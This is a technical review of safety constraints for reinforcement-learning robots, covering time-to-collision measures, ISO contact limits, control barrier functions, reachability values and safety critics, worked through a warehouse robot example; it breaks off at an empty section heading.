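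*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) gives 1.5 seconds as a common threshold for a critical TTC and separates measures that are available during an encounter from those that come too late to affect it. TTC is available during the encounter, but post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another entering it, is known only once the second has arrived. It can still serve as a training cost in simulation or as an acceptance measure, but it cannot trigger the brakes.

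Thresholds transfer badly between settings. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection*, point out that a time-to-collision (TTC) of 3 seconds could be dangerous at motorway speed but harmless in a cooperative lane change or on the approach to an urban junction. This calibration failure follows from how such measures are built. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) observes that they derive risk from an assumption about motion, which for TTC is that speeds stay constant, and are not fitted to observed collisions.

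Even when researchers do compare a measure with collisions, the strength of the relationship can vary from place to place. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking, recorded from cars using Google's navigation, with about ten years of police-reported crashes on some 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, after adjustment for road type and layout. But the coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. With natural logarithms, ten times as much hard braking corresponds to 70% more crashes in Virginia and 5% more in California. A cost limit depends on the size of this relationship, which differed greatly between the states even though its direction was the same.

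### From near misses to crash counts

Extreme value theory can be used to estimate the absolute risk of a crash from near misses, without waiting for crashes to happen. The method models how quickly near misses become rarer as they get more severe, then extends that pattern to the point of collision.

Choose a threshold $u$, say a TTC of 1 second, and record for each near miss the amount $y$ by which its lowest TTC fell below $u$. A collision is a TTC of zero, so $y=u$. For a sufficiently extreme threshold, theory says that these amounts approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution whatever the distribution of ordinary encounters looks like. The chance that a near miss goes all the way is then

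$$P(\text{collision}\mid\text{near miss})=\Big(1+\frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ describes how far near misses typically go past the threshold, and the shape $\xi$ describes how fast the tail decays. If $\xi$ is negative, the tail ends $\sigma/|\xi|$ past the threshold, and the probability of a collision is zero when a collision lies beyond that point.

The expected number of collisions depends heavily on $\xi$, a parameter that describes events nobody has yet seen. Suppose $u=1$, $\sigma=0.25$ and $\xi=-0.2$. The probability of a collision per near miss is then $0.2^5=0.00032$, so the expected number at a site with 2,000 near misses a year is 0.64 a year. If $\xi$ is $-0.1$ instead, the expected number is 12, and if it is $-0.25$, collisions are impossible.

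The cleanest test comes from a driving simulator, where collisions are harmless and all of them are recorded. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (Cavadas, Lima Azevedo and colleagues, 2018) reports 1,287 overtaking manoeuvres by 100 volunteers on simulated two-lane roads. Of these, 463 ended with a time to collision with the oncoming car below 1.5 seconds, and another nine ended in head-on collisions. The collision rate among these 472 critical manoeuvres was 1.9%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 3.1%. Two of the same researchers had earlier fitted an extreme value model to the near misses alone. Its parameters imply a rate of 1.8% if the printed scale of 0.0383 is a misprint for 0.383 (the printed value would rule out any collision). The two rates agree well, but nine collisions are too few to reveal an error smaller than about half the true rate.

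Crashes are harder to predict on real roads. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, simulated five signal-controlled junctions in Leeds and compared the predictions with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023. One simulator moved cars by fixed rules, and the other used a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. Each simulated every junction for an hour, five times. The researchers then predicted crash rates by fitting extreme value models to the simulated near misses. A prediction counted as correct if it fell inside the 95% interval for the junction's true crash rate.

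| Source of the prediction | Hits |
|---|---|
| Near misses from fixed rules | 0 of 5 |
| Near misses from the learned model, one fit per run | 5 of 5 |
| Near misses from the learned model, runs pooled | 3 of 5 |
| Crashes in the learned simulation, counted directly | 0 of 5 |

The rule-based cars produced unnatural clusters of near misses, and the fits were invalid at four junctions and predicted zero crashes at the fifth. Liu and colleagues had left the rules at their default settings, and they note that earlier studies succeeded after tuning them to each site. The learned model's own crashes were useless for estimating the real crash rate. At one junction it crashed 27 times in five simulated hours, equivalent to 47,304 crashes a year, when the real rate was 2.67 a year. Its training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes, so it had learned how people get into dangerous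 situations but not how they fail to avoid a crash. Simulated contact counts may be unreliable for the same reason when a warehouse policy is trained against simulated workers.

The five hits out of five are weaker evidence than they look. The junctions each had between one and eight crashes in three years, so the intervals are wide, and a guess of 1.5 crashes a year everywhere would also have scored five out of five. Repeated runs also disagreed about the tail, with shape estimates at one junction ranging from $-0.42$ to $-0.04$. The published formula also seems to omit a factor. The fitted probability applies to each near miss, so a yearly total needs the yearly number of near misses, as in the 2,000 above, but the formula multiplies only by the number of hours in a year divided by the number simulated. This affects the close match to real crash counts, but not the finding that the untuned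 rules fail.

Other studies have no crashes to compare with. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) fitted extreme value models to data from Waymo's self-driving cars and checked them against observed near misses. The predictions included too many severe near misses and too few milder ones, which is a reason to doubt extrapolations to crashes. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, report AUCs of 0.75 to 0.89 for "crash-occurrence risk" along a road in Miami. They define that risk as the probability that TTC falls below a threshold, so their results show that near misses can be predicted but don't test whether near misses predict crashes.

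Results also depend on the amount of data and how analysts handle it. Nazir, Ali and Haque (2024) used 144 hours of video from three junctions in Brisbane in *Effects of sample size on pedestrian crash risk estimation from traffic conflicts*, and found that samples that were too small gave poor predictions with large uncertainties. Niu, Sayed and colleagues (2024) studied four junctions in Surrey, British Columbia, in *A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques*. They found that a threshold that adapts to conditions predicted crashes more accurately than a fixed one, and that which of two standard methods ranked higher depended on the safety measure.

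*Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) concludes that surrogate measures rank severity reliably but do not reliably estimate absolute risk, and the validation record supports this. A designer can reasonably use TTC to decide which of two policies is safer on the same floor, but cannot convert a limit of "five critical encounters per thousand deliveries" into a known number of injuries per year.

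### Contact between robots and people

For robots that share space with people, researchers can measure something closer to the harm by testing when pressure on the body becomes painful. The current standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2:2025, limits contact force and pressure for each region of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces these limits to an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, from which the new standard adopts them unchanged. The limits rest mainly on a study in Mainz, where researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when pressure turned into pain. For impacts of under half a second, the permitted force and pressure are at least twice as high.

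A policy needs to know before contact whether it would break such a limit. The standard's model treats robot and body part as two masses, $m_R$ and $m_H$, with a spring of stiffness $k$ between them for the soft tissue. The robot arrives at speed $v$ and compresses the spring until both masses move together. At that moment the tissue has stored $\tfrac12\frac{m_Rm_H}{m_R+m_H}v^2$ of the robot's energy. A spring under force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. Setting the two equal at the largest permitted force gives the largest permitted speed:

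$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}}.$$

Suppose the warehouse robot has a mass of 150 kg, and take a force limit of 260 N and a stiffness of 60,000 N/m as illustrative values for a brief knock on the leg. The standard assigns a leg the mass of the whole body, 75 kg, because a person standing on it cannot pull it away. The top speed is then 15 cm/s. If the worker's leg is pinned against a shelf, $m_H$ is effectively infinite and the top speed falls to 9 cm/s. Zanella and colleagues recommend this calculation for trapped limbs, which the standard handles only by lowering the force limit. A robot that never exceeded 15 cm/s would be too slow for deliveries, so the limit has to apply only where the robot could not stop in time.

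Force alone does not distinguish a flat bumper from a sharp bracket. Pressure does, because it is force divided by contact area. For a given pressure limit, halving the area halves both the permitted force and the permitted speed. However, a broad shove can knock a worker over at a pressure too low to bruise. A heavy robot has plenty of energy left after the tissue has absorbed some of it, and neither force nor pressure accounts for the worker's head hitting the floor.

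| Constraint quantity | When it is available | Typical miss | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | At every step | Fast approach from outside the limit | Slow pass at close range |
| Contact force | On contact, or predicted from speed and mass | Sharp edge; fall after a push | Broad contact that does not hurt |
| Contact pressure | As for force, if the contact area is known | Fall after a push | Brief pain without injury |
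| Injury probability | Computed from a model of the impact | People or impacts unlike those in the data | Light contact to which the model gives some risk |

Because the limits mark the onset of pain, many contacts that exceed them would injure no one. It is better for a safety limit to be too strict than too lenient. However, the limits come from a sample of healthy adults, so they are too high for a worker who is frail or recovering from an injury.

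The 2025 standard also newly requires installers to measure forces and pressures in contact events, and it distinguishes brief impacts from sustained squeezing, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023) sets out the test methods. These measurements suit acceptance tests, where engineers can drive the robot into an instrument instead of a person. However, the scope of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes the hazards of a mobile platform's own movement. The limits are a sensible reference for the warehouse robot, but meeting them does not make its driving compliant with any standard.

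Injury probability looks ideal as a constraint quantity because it measures the harm almost directly. Researchers usually estimate it from impact force $F$ with a logistic curve, $p(F)=1/(1+e^{-(a+bF)})$, fitted to impact tests with injury or no injury as the outcome. The curve is smooth and its slope, $b\,p(1-p)$, is never zero, so it gives a training algorithm a direction for improvement at every force.

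An injury-risk curve is smooth because of the formula fitted to the data, regardless of the number of tests. Suppose that half of the impacts at 400 N cause an injury, and that a laboratory has made ten tests at 600 N. The fitted curve gives a risk of 11% at 100 N if eight of those tests cause an injury, but 3.6% if nine do. One test result therefore changes the estimated risk threefold at the low forces where a safe robot should operate. The first curve also gives a 6% risk of injury at zero force. Improving the estimate takes many low-force tests, because 20 impacts without an injury are still compatible with a true risk of 14%. Real injury data are scarce, and much of what exists comes from car-crash research on impacts far more violent than a robot's. If a designer uses such a curve to limit the risk to 1%, the resulting force limit depends mostly on the curve's assumed shape.

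### How optimisation weakens a proxy

Suppose a designer requires a time-to-collision (TTC) of at least 1.5 seconds, and this constraint passes every check on a year of logs from hand-pushed trolleys. There is a general argument that it will track the harm less well once a policy has been trained to satisfy it.

A cost based on time to collision (TTC) can miss dangerous situations. A robot that follows 10 centimetres behind a worker at exactly the worker's pace has an infinite TTC and incurs no cost, but it hits the worker's heels at the first hesitation. The policy can get into such situations because it sets its own speed. It also benefits from them, because hanging back two metres in a busy aisle lets other people step into the gap. Over millions of simulated steps, it will probably learn to follow this closely. If it does, it will tailgate far more than people with trolleys did, and the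 logs of those people will have made the cost look like a better measure of harm than it is for the robot.

A constraint creates less pressure to lower the measured cost than an objective does, because a policy already within the limit gains nothing by lowering the cost further. But training still favors whichever policy within the limit earns the most reward, and one way to earn more is to take risks that the cost function doesn't measure.

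How much damage this does depends on the errors. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies each have a measured cost equal to their true risk plus an independent error, with risk and error both normally distributed with the same spread. The candidate with the lowest measured cost will look about 4.6 standard deviations (of true risk) safer than the average, but will be only about 2.3 safer. The measured cost overstates the improvement, but the selected policy is still safer, so optimising a proxy makes it less trustworthy without always causing harm. Harm requires something like the tailgating case, where the policy can reliably reach a large error. Costs that a network learns from data can contain many such errors.

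Safety margins are the usual defence against measurement error, and they work when the error is bounded. If clearance readings are off by at most 10 centimetres, requiring an extra 10 centimetres covers the worst case, even if the policy learns to exploit the error. A margin on time to collision (TTC) doesn't prevent tailgating, because a car following closely at the same speed as the car ahead has an infinite TTC and still passes when the threshold is raised from 1.5 to 3 seconds.

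Adding a second constraint quantity works better there. A minimum clearance of half a metre, for example, rules out following at 10 centimetres, so the policy can exploit only situations that both limits miss. If each limit independently misses 10% of dangerous situations, both miss only 1%. Two versions of time to collision (TTC) would miss the same situations because both assume that nobody changes speed, whereas clearance, speed near people and predicted contact force fail for different reasons. However, each extra limit adds false alarms, and enough of them may keep a robot from entering a busy aisle at all.

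Neither defence covers unforeseen errors, so checks on the trained policy should concentrate on episodes that the cost function rates as safe. Reviewers who look only at high-cost episodes can find false alarms but not missed dangers. If they watch 200 randomly chosen low-cost deliveries and see nothing dangerous, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of such deliveries contain a danger they would have recognised. They need a new sample after each round of retraining, because the new policy may exploit a different gap in the cost function.

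## Measuring danger before the violation happens

A clearance measurement can be accurate and smooth but still show the danger too late to prevent a collision. Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 2 m/s, its brakes respond after 0.2 seconds, and they then slow it by 2 m/s every second. It travels 0.4 m before braking starts and $2^2/(2\times 2)=1$ m while braking, so it needs 1.4 m to stop. If a worker is standing 1 m straight ahead, a collision is already unavoidable, and the robot will hit the worker at about 1.3 m/s. A cost on clearance is still zero at this point because the clearance is above the half-metre limit.

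The cost becomes positive a quarter of a second later, when no action can prevent the impact. A policy in training can still learn from this late cost because it counts towards the total for the delivery, but the policy may need many simulated collisions to link the cost to the earlier decision to drive fast. On the real robot, a monitor that relies on this cost would detect the danger too late to prevent the collision. Derajić (2026) notes in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that a robot may also be unable to avoid a distant obstacle because of its heading or because the obstacle is moving.

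### Stopping distance

The simplest remedy is to subtract the stopping distance from the clearance. With $d$ as the clearance, $v$ the speed, $\tau$ the delay and $b$ the braking deceleration, the constraint quantity becomes

$$h=d-0.5-\Big(\tau v+\frac{v^2}{2b}\Big).$$

For the robot above, $h=1-0.5-1.4=-0.9$ m. At 2 m/s, the robot now incurs a cost whenever the clearance is under 1.9 m, the shortest distance from which it can stop with half a metre of clearance left. Slowing by 0.1 m/s immediately raises $h$ by about 12 cm but doesn't change the present clearance.

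The designer has to know how well the robot brakes. If a heavy load or a dusty floor cuts the deceleration to 1.5 m/s², the stopping distance rises from 1.4 to 1.7 m. Even with normal braking, the robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop, and a worker who walks towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.8 m in that time, so they need to be 3.2 m apart when it starts to stop. If the designer assumes that anyone nearby might do this, the robot has to drive much more slowly. With 1.4 m between them, its top safe speed falls from 2 to 0.93 m/s.

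A fixed time gap is simpler. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) uses one for cruise control, requiring the distance to the vehicle ahead to exceed a constant times the follower's speed. A gap of 0.7 seconds gives the correct 1.4 m at 2 m/s. But it requires 0.7 m at 1 m/s, when the robot needs only 0.45 m, and only 2.1 m at 3 m/s, when the robot needs 2.85 m.

### One-step safety signals

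Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learned the effect of each action from data instead of assuming a braking formula. Their *safety signal* $\bar c(s)$ is a measurement that must stay below a limit $C$, such as a temperature or, for the robot, the negative of its clearance. A small neural network $g(s)$ estimates how much each component of the action $a$ changes the signal over one time step, so the next value is roughly $\bar c(s)+g(s)^\top a$. They trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task before reinforcement learning began.

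A "safety layer" then replaces the policy's proposed action $\mu$ with the nearest action whose predicted signal respects the limit:

$$a^*=\mu-\left[\frac{g^\top\mu+\bar c-C}{g^\top g}\right]^+g,$$

where $[x]^+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the action is the robot's speed, the clearance is 0.6 m and the policy proposes 2 m/s. With $\bar c=-0.6$, $C=-0.5$ and $g=0.1$, the bracket is $(0.2-0.6+0.5)/0.01=10$. The corrected speed is $2-10\times0.1=1$ m/s, which brings the robot exactly to the half-metre limit after a tenth of a second.

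Dalal and colleagues tested their method on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay within walls, and recorded no violations in ten runs of each task. They also tried adding a penalty to the reward for approaching a wall. They tested six widths for the penalty zone, and many episodes ended in a violation at every width.

Predicting one step ahead is not enough for a machine with momentum. If the robot's action is an acceleration, then at 2 m/s it covers 20 cm in one step, and full braking shortens that by only 1 cm. If it is 0.6 m from an obstacle and must stay at least 0.5 m away, it would have to brake at 20 m/s², ten times its maximum. The linear model also has no term for coasting, so it predicts no change when the action is zero. Dalal and colleagues allowed for momentum by starting the correction early, which in one spaceship task meant at a distance from the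 wall of 5% of the corridor's width. This margin serves as a stopping distance, but it is constant, whereas braking distance grows with the square of speed.

The formula also assumes that only one limit needs a correction at a time. That caused no trouble in the tests, but in a narrow aisle a correction away from one shelf could push the robot towards the other. Accurate predictions also do not guarantee a good safety layer. When the training data came from holding one random action for a whole episode, the network predicted the signal more accurately but protected the system less well.

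### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h$ starts the correction earlier, because it limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. Without the earlier allowance for sensor error, the condition is that in every state $x$ some available action $u$ satisfies

$$L_fh(x)+L_gh(x)\,u\;\ge\;-\alpha(h(x)),$$

where the left side is again the rate of change of $h$. Since $\alpha(0)=0$, $h$ may not fall at all once it reaches zero. Ames and colleagues review the proof that any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys this inequality keeps the system in the safe set. If noise pushes the system slightly outside, the same inequality draws it back.

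The choice of $\alpha$ sets how early the robot slows. Take $h=d-0.5$, let the action be the speed, and let $\alpha(h)=kh$, so that the speed may not exceed $k(d-0.5)$. With $k=1$ per second, a robot at 2 m/s starts to slow at a clearance of 2.5 m and never has to brake harder than 2 m/s², its limit. With $k=4$, it starts at 1 m and would have to brake at 8 m/s². Sabouni, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Receding Horizon Control using Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, explain that in general a shallow slope makes the controller overcautious, while a steep one can require more control than the machine has. Even with $k=1$, the robot starts to slow a metre earlier than under the stopping-distance rule, which, ignoring the delay, would let it hold 2 m/s until the clearance was 1.5 m.

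The inequality contains a derivative of $h$, so $h$ has to be differentiable. The action must also affect that derivative. If the action is an acceleration, clearance doesn't meet this requirement, because its rate of change is $-v$ and the robot can't change its speed instantly. One solution is to differentiate clearance a second time, which brings in the acceleration, and constrain a combination of the clearance and its derivatives. Another is to include speed in $h$. For $h=d-0.5-v^2/2b$, the rate of change under acceleration $u$ is $-v-vu/b$. Full braking, $u=-b$, makes this zero, so the robot can satisfy the inequality wherever $h$ is zero or more. The stopping-distance margin is therefore a control barrier function for a robot approaching a stationary person.

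In a more general method from Ames and colleagues, the designer chooses an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and defines $h$ as the lowest clearance that would occur during it. For straight-line braking, this gives the formula above. Other manoeuvres usually need a simulation at every step. The theorem also requires the lowest clearance to occur at a single point of the manoeuvre.

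A filter that enforces a barrier can also keep a robot from finishing its job. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists endless loops and unwanted resting points among the possible effects. For example, a robot whose destination is directly behind a pallet may stop in front of the pallet and stay there.

### Training with a barrier

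The amount by which an action violates the barrier inequality can also serve as a training cost. With $h=d-0.5$ and $k=1$, a robot that drives at 2 m/s towards a worker 1.5 m away exceeds the permitted speed by 1 m/s, so it incurs a cost while it is still a metre from the clearance limit.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) added such a term to the reward and filtered the policy's actions during training. They tested each policy in 1,000 random simulated environments, where success meant reaching a goal without hitting an obstacle or a wall.

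| Training | Success with a filter in use | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

With the filter removed, the policy that had trained with only a filter did worse than the policy with no safety training. The filter had corrected the policy's dangerous actions, so training did little to discourage them. The reward term accounts for most of the improvement, and the gap between 91.9% and 92.7% could be chance. When the simulator added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the gap widened to 87.6% against 91.7%. The robot in this test could set its velocity directly, which is the easiest case for a barrier. Yang and colleagues also trained a real humanoid robot that avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

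Keeping the filter on during deployment is safer if its model of the machine is accurate. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test that certifies a policy by running it on fresh episodes to bound the probability that an episode is unsafe. With a filter added after training, 114 of 120 policies passed, compared with 78 without it. Of the two navigation tasks, the method failed on the one where the controls had less influence over the motion. A check before training had already shown this difference. With the filter in place during training, 4 of 10 runs stalled until the researchers penalised its corrections.

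### Kinks in distance functions

Clearance is not differentiable everywhere. Suppose a robot drives down the middle of an aisle with half a metre to spare on each side, and let $x$ be its offset from the centre. The distances to the shelves are $0.5+x$ and $0.5-x$, and the clearance is the smaller of the two, $0.5-|x|$. Its slope jumps from $+1$ to $-1$ at the centre. A centimetre of sensor noise can therefore make a filter that reacts only to the nearer shelf switch between steering left and right.

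*Using Circulation to Mitigate Spurious Equilibria in Control Barrier Function* (2023) gives the general rule that the minimum of several distances has a kink wherever two of them tie for smallest, unless their gradients agree. A single obstacle can cause the same problem. When a flat-fronted robot faces a flat shelf, a slight turn moves the closest point from one corner of the robot to the other. Even where the distance is smooth, its second and higher derivatives can be extremely large, which leads to excessive or rapidly changing commands, according to *A Differentiable Distance Metric for Robotics Through Generalized Alternating Projection* (2025).

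A common repair replaces the minimum of $m$ distances with a smooth approximation,

$$-\eta\ln\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-d_i/\eta},$$

where a larger $\eta$ gives a smoother result. This never exceeds the true minimum and falls short of it by at most $\eta\ln m$. With $\eta=5$ cm and ten people, the largest error is 11.5 cm, which occurs when all ten are equally far away. The 2023 paper uses the average of the exponentials instead of their sum. That reverses the error, so a single person close to the robot, with nine others far off, can appear 11.5 cm further away than they are. A designer who uses the averaged version for a safety limit should subtract $\eta\ln m$ from it.

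Smoothing the distance between two complicated shapes is harder. Gonçalves and Rodrigues (2026), in *h-NESDF*, take a weighted average over points on one object's surface, with most of the weight on those nearest the other object. As the objects turn, the weight shifts gradually between points. The result is infinitely differentiable, but it may be slightly positive when the objects overlap. Less smoothing reduces this error but brings back sharper changes in slope.

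*Geometry-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Collision Avoidance via Bernstein Polynomial Approximations* (2026) suggests giving each obstacle its own constraint when a combined one makes the robot too cautious. This decouples the obstacles, but in a crowded aisle there may be no action that satisfies every constraint at once.

### Reachability values

A stopping-distance rule assumes that the robot will brake. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead considers every sequence of actions and finds the one that keeps the lowest future clearance as high as possible. That clearance is the state's *value*, $V$. If it is negative, a collision is unavoidable under the assumed model. With $h(s)$ as the present clearance and $f(s,a)$ as the state that follows action $a$, *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the recursion

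$$V(s)=\min\Big\{h(s),\;\max_a V(f(s,a))\Big\}.$$

The computation starts from the states in which the robot is already touching something. It then marks the states from which every action leads to one of those, and repeats this step backwards in time.

For the robot 1 m from a standing worker, braking gives $1-1.4=-0.4$ m. Swerving would not help, because moving 60 cm sideways at 2 m/s² takes 0.77 seconds plus the delay, and the robot covers 1.9 m in that time. Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, while swerving distance grows only in proportion to speed, so swerving becomes better above about 3 m/s. The extra computation gains little for a slow robot and one stationary person but is more useful for faster vehicles. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies it to cars in extreme manoeuvres.

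The classical method needs a model of the dynamics and stores the value on a grid. Describing the robot's heading, speed and position relative to one standing worker takes four variables, so a grid with 100 points per variable has 100 million entries. A second worker who walks about adds four more variables and raises this to $10^{16}$. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) put the practical limit at about six variables. They also warn that planning for the worst disturbance can be too conservative. If the plan assumes that any worker might step in any direction at any moment, most of a busy aisle may have a negative value.

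Neural networks can approximate the value for larger systems. Because $V$ never exceeds the present clearance, Derajić trains a network to predict only the difference between the two, and forces that difference to be zero or more, so no error in the network can make a detected obstacle look like free space. The network can still underestimate the room that a fast robot needs. If it predicts 1 m instead of 1.4 m at 2 m/s, a clearance of 1.2 m will count as safe. In simulations and on real ground and flying robots, his methods avoided collisions better than purely geometric ones, particularly when obstacles moved. One of his methods handles systems with up to 13 variables.

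Values also have kinks where the best manoeuvre changes abruptly. When a fast robot heads straight for a person, for example, swerving left and swerving right may be equally good, but a small shift to either side makes one better. A policy that chooses actions from a single bell curve has a related problem, because averaging the two swerves means driving straight ahead.

### Safety critics

A *safety critic* is a network that learns from experience to predict the future cost of a state or an action. One kind estimates a reachability value. The recursion above doesn't guarantee that learning will converge, so Ganai and colleagues recommend a discounted version. In the sign convention used here, it is

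$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{h(s),\;\max_a V(f(s,a))\Big\},$$

with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The discount makes the critic more optimistic about danger further ahead. For the robot 1 m from the worker, with ten steps a second and braking as the only option, $\gamma=0.99$ gives $-0.34$ m, close to the exact $-0.40$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value is $+0.10$ m, so even a perfectly trained critic would classify an unavoidable collision as safe.

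When the environment is random, almost every state has some chance of an eventual violation, so considering the worst possible future is of little use to the designer. A critic can instead estimate the probability of a violation. Achiam's smoother training cost was a critic of this type and predicted the chance of entering an unsafe state within 20 steps.

Another kind of critic estimates the discounted sum of future costs, $C(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k\gamma^k c(x_k)\big]$, which standard reinforcement learning can already compute. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, proved that a low enough sum marks a state as safe. Suppose every unsafe state costs at least $\hat c$, and let $C_{\min}$ be the lowest sum that any state can have. An unsafe state then has a sum of at least

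$$\bar\xi=\hat c+\gamma\,C_{\min},$$

so any state below $\bar\xi$ must be safe. If costs are never negative, and some state has no future cost at all, the threshold is simply $\hat c$. It can be far lower if the designer gives credit for good behaviour. With a cost of 1 for a violation, a credit of 0.1 for every step in open space and $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold could be as low as $1-0.99\times10=-8.9$. A state in which the robot is touching someone could have a sum of $-8.9$ if a long, empty corridor came next.

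This result guarantees only that the current state is safe. An indicator cost with no credits also bounds the risk at later steps. A violation within the next $K$ steps adds at least $\gamma^K$ to the sum, so its probability is at most $C(x)/\gamma^K$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a sum of 0.05, the chance of a violation in the next ten seconds is at most 14% if the critic is accurate and the policy stays the same. Curi and colleagues obtain a guarantee over many steps by also requiring the expected sum to fall at each step. In *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023) point out that a graded cost makes such a critic easier to train but may certify fewer states.

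Constraining the worst future state helps only if the learned reachability critic estimates it well, and results with these critics have been both very good and very bad. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) trained one alongside a policy that can represent several distinct manoeuvres, such as passing on the left or on the right. Over five training runs, this method averaged 0.0 and 0.5 violations per episode on simulated running and swimming tasks with a speed limit. A method that limits only the expected total number of violations averaged about 28 on both tasks, slightly over its limit of 25. An earlier reachability method averaged 392 on the running task because two of its five runs broke the speed limit at almost every step.

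If the critic's error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, a safety margin of $\varepsilon$ keeps it from accepting any unsafe state. Li and his co-authors prove this but used no margin in their experiments, and they acknowledge that it is hard to know when such a bound holds. They instead measured the *false-safe rate*, the share of starting states classified as safe by a critic from which its policy went on to violate the constraint. The expected-total method had the highest rate on all three of their aircraft tasks. A designer can run the same test on the warehouse robot in simulation, and should include starts at full speed with a worker between 1 and 2 m away, where clearance looks acceptable but the robot may already be unable to stop in time.

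## Which gradients need a differentiable cost

Some safety costs can be used in training without having a derivative, although a control barrier function must have one. Policies trained with PPO learned to reduce Safety Gym's indicator cost, which has no useful slope anywhere. Training needs the gradient of the *expected* cost, averaged over the randomness in the policy's actions, and this average can change smoothly even when the cost of a single step jumps. Only one of the two main ways to estimate this gradient differentiates the cost itself.

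### The score-function gradient

Let $\tau$ be one episode, $C(\tau)$ its total cost, and $p_\theta(\tau)$ its probability density under a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The expected cost is $J_c(\theta)=\int p_\theta(\tau)\,C(\tau)\,d\tau$. The parameters affect only the density, and $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, so

$$\nabla J_c=\int \nabla p_\theta(\tau)\,C(\tau)\,d\tau=\mathbb{E}\big[C(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

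The density of an episode is a product of three kinds of terms: the probability of the starting state, of each action given the state, and of each next state given the state and action. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the action terms depend on $\theta$:

$$\nabla J_c=\mathbb{E}\Big[C(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

This formula uses the value of the cost but no derivatives of the cost or the physics. Updating the policy with it makes the actions in costly episodes less likely. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) proved that the estimate is correct on average under mild conditions, even when the cost and the dynamics both have jumps.

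The disadvantage is that the gradient estimate is noisy, because it weights every action in the episode by the same total cost. Suh and colleagues' bound on the variance grows with the number of time steps and action dimensions, and shrinks as the policy's actions become more random. Algorithms reduce the noise by subtracting from $C$ a baseline such as the usual cost from the current state. This leaves the average gradient unchanged because $\nabla\log p_\theta$ averages to zero.

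### The pathwise gradient

The alternative is to write each action as $a_t=\mu_\theta(s_t)+\sigma w_t$, where $\mu_\theta$ is the policy's average action and $w_t$ is standard normal noise. With the noise held fixed, the whole episode is an ordinary function of $\theta$. If the next state is $f(s_t,a_t)$ and the cost of a step is $c(s_t)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{ds_{t+1}}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial s}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\frac{da_t}{d\theta},\qquad \frac{dC}{d\theta}=\sum_t\frac{\partial c}{\partial s}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta}.$$

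The estimate is the average of $dC/d\theta$ over many draws of the noise. It requires the derivatives of both the cost and the dynamics, so it needs a differentiable simulator or a learned model.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives towards a standing worker at a constant speed $\theta$, with its position updated ten times a second. After $t$ steps, each extra metre per second has reduced the clearance by $0.1t$ metres. If the cost is the shortfall below half a metre, its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $0.1t$ at every step inside the limit, so one episode is enough to tell that the robot should slow down and how quickly the cost would fall if it did. If the cost is instead an indicator of being inside the limit, $\partial c/\partial s$ is zero at every step, so the whole gradient is zero.

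Even the pathwise gradient can work with a cost that is continuous but has no derivative at a few points, such as the point where the shortfall begins, because the noise lands exactly on those points with probability zero. A jump in the cost, however, does cause an error in the gradient.

### Which methods use which

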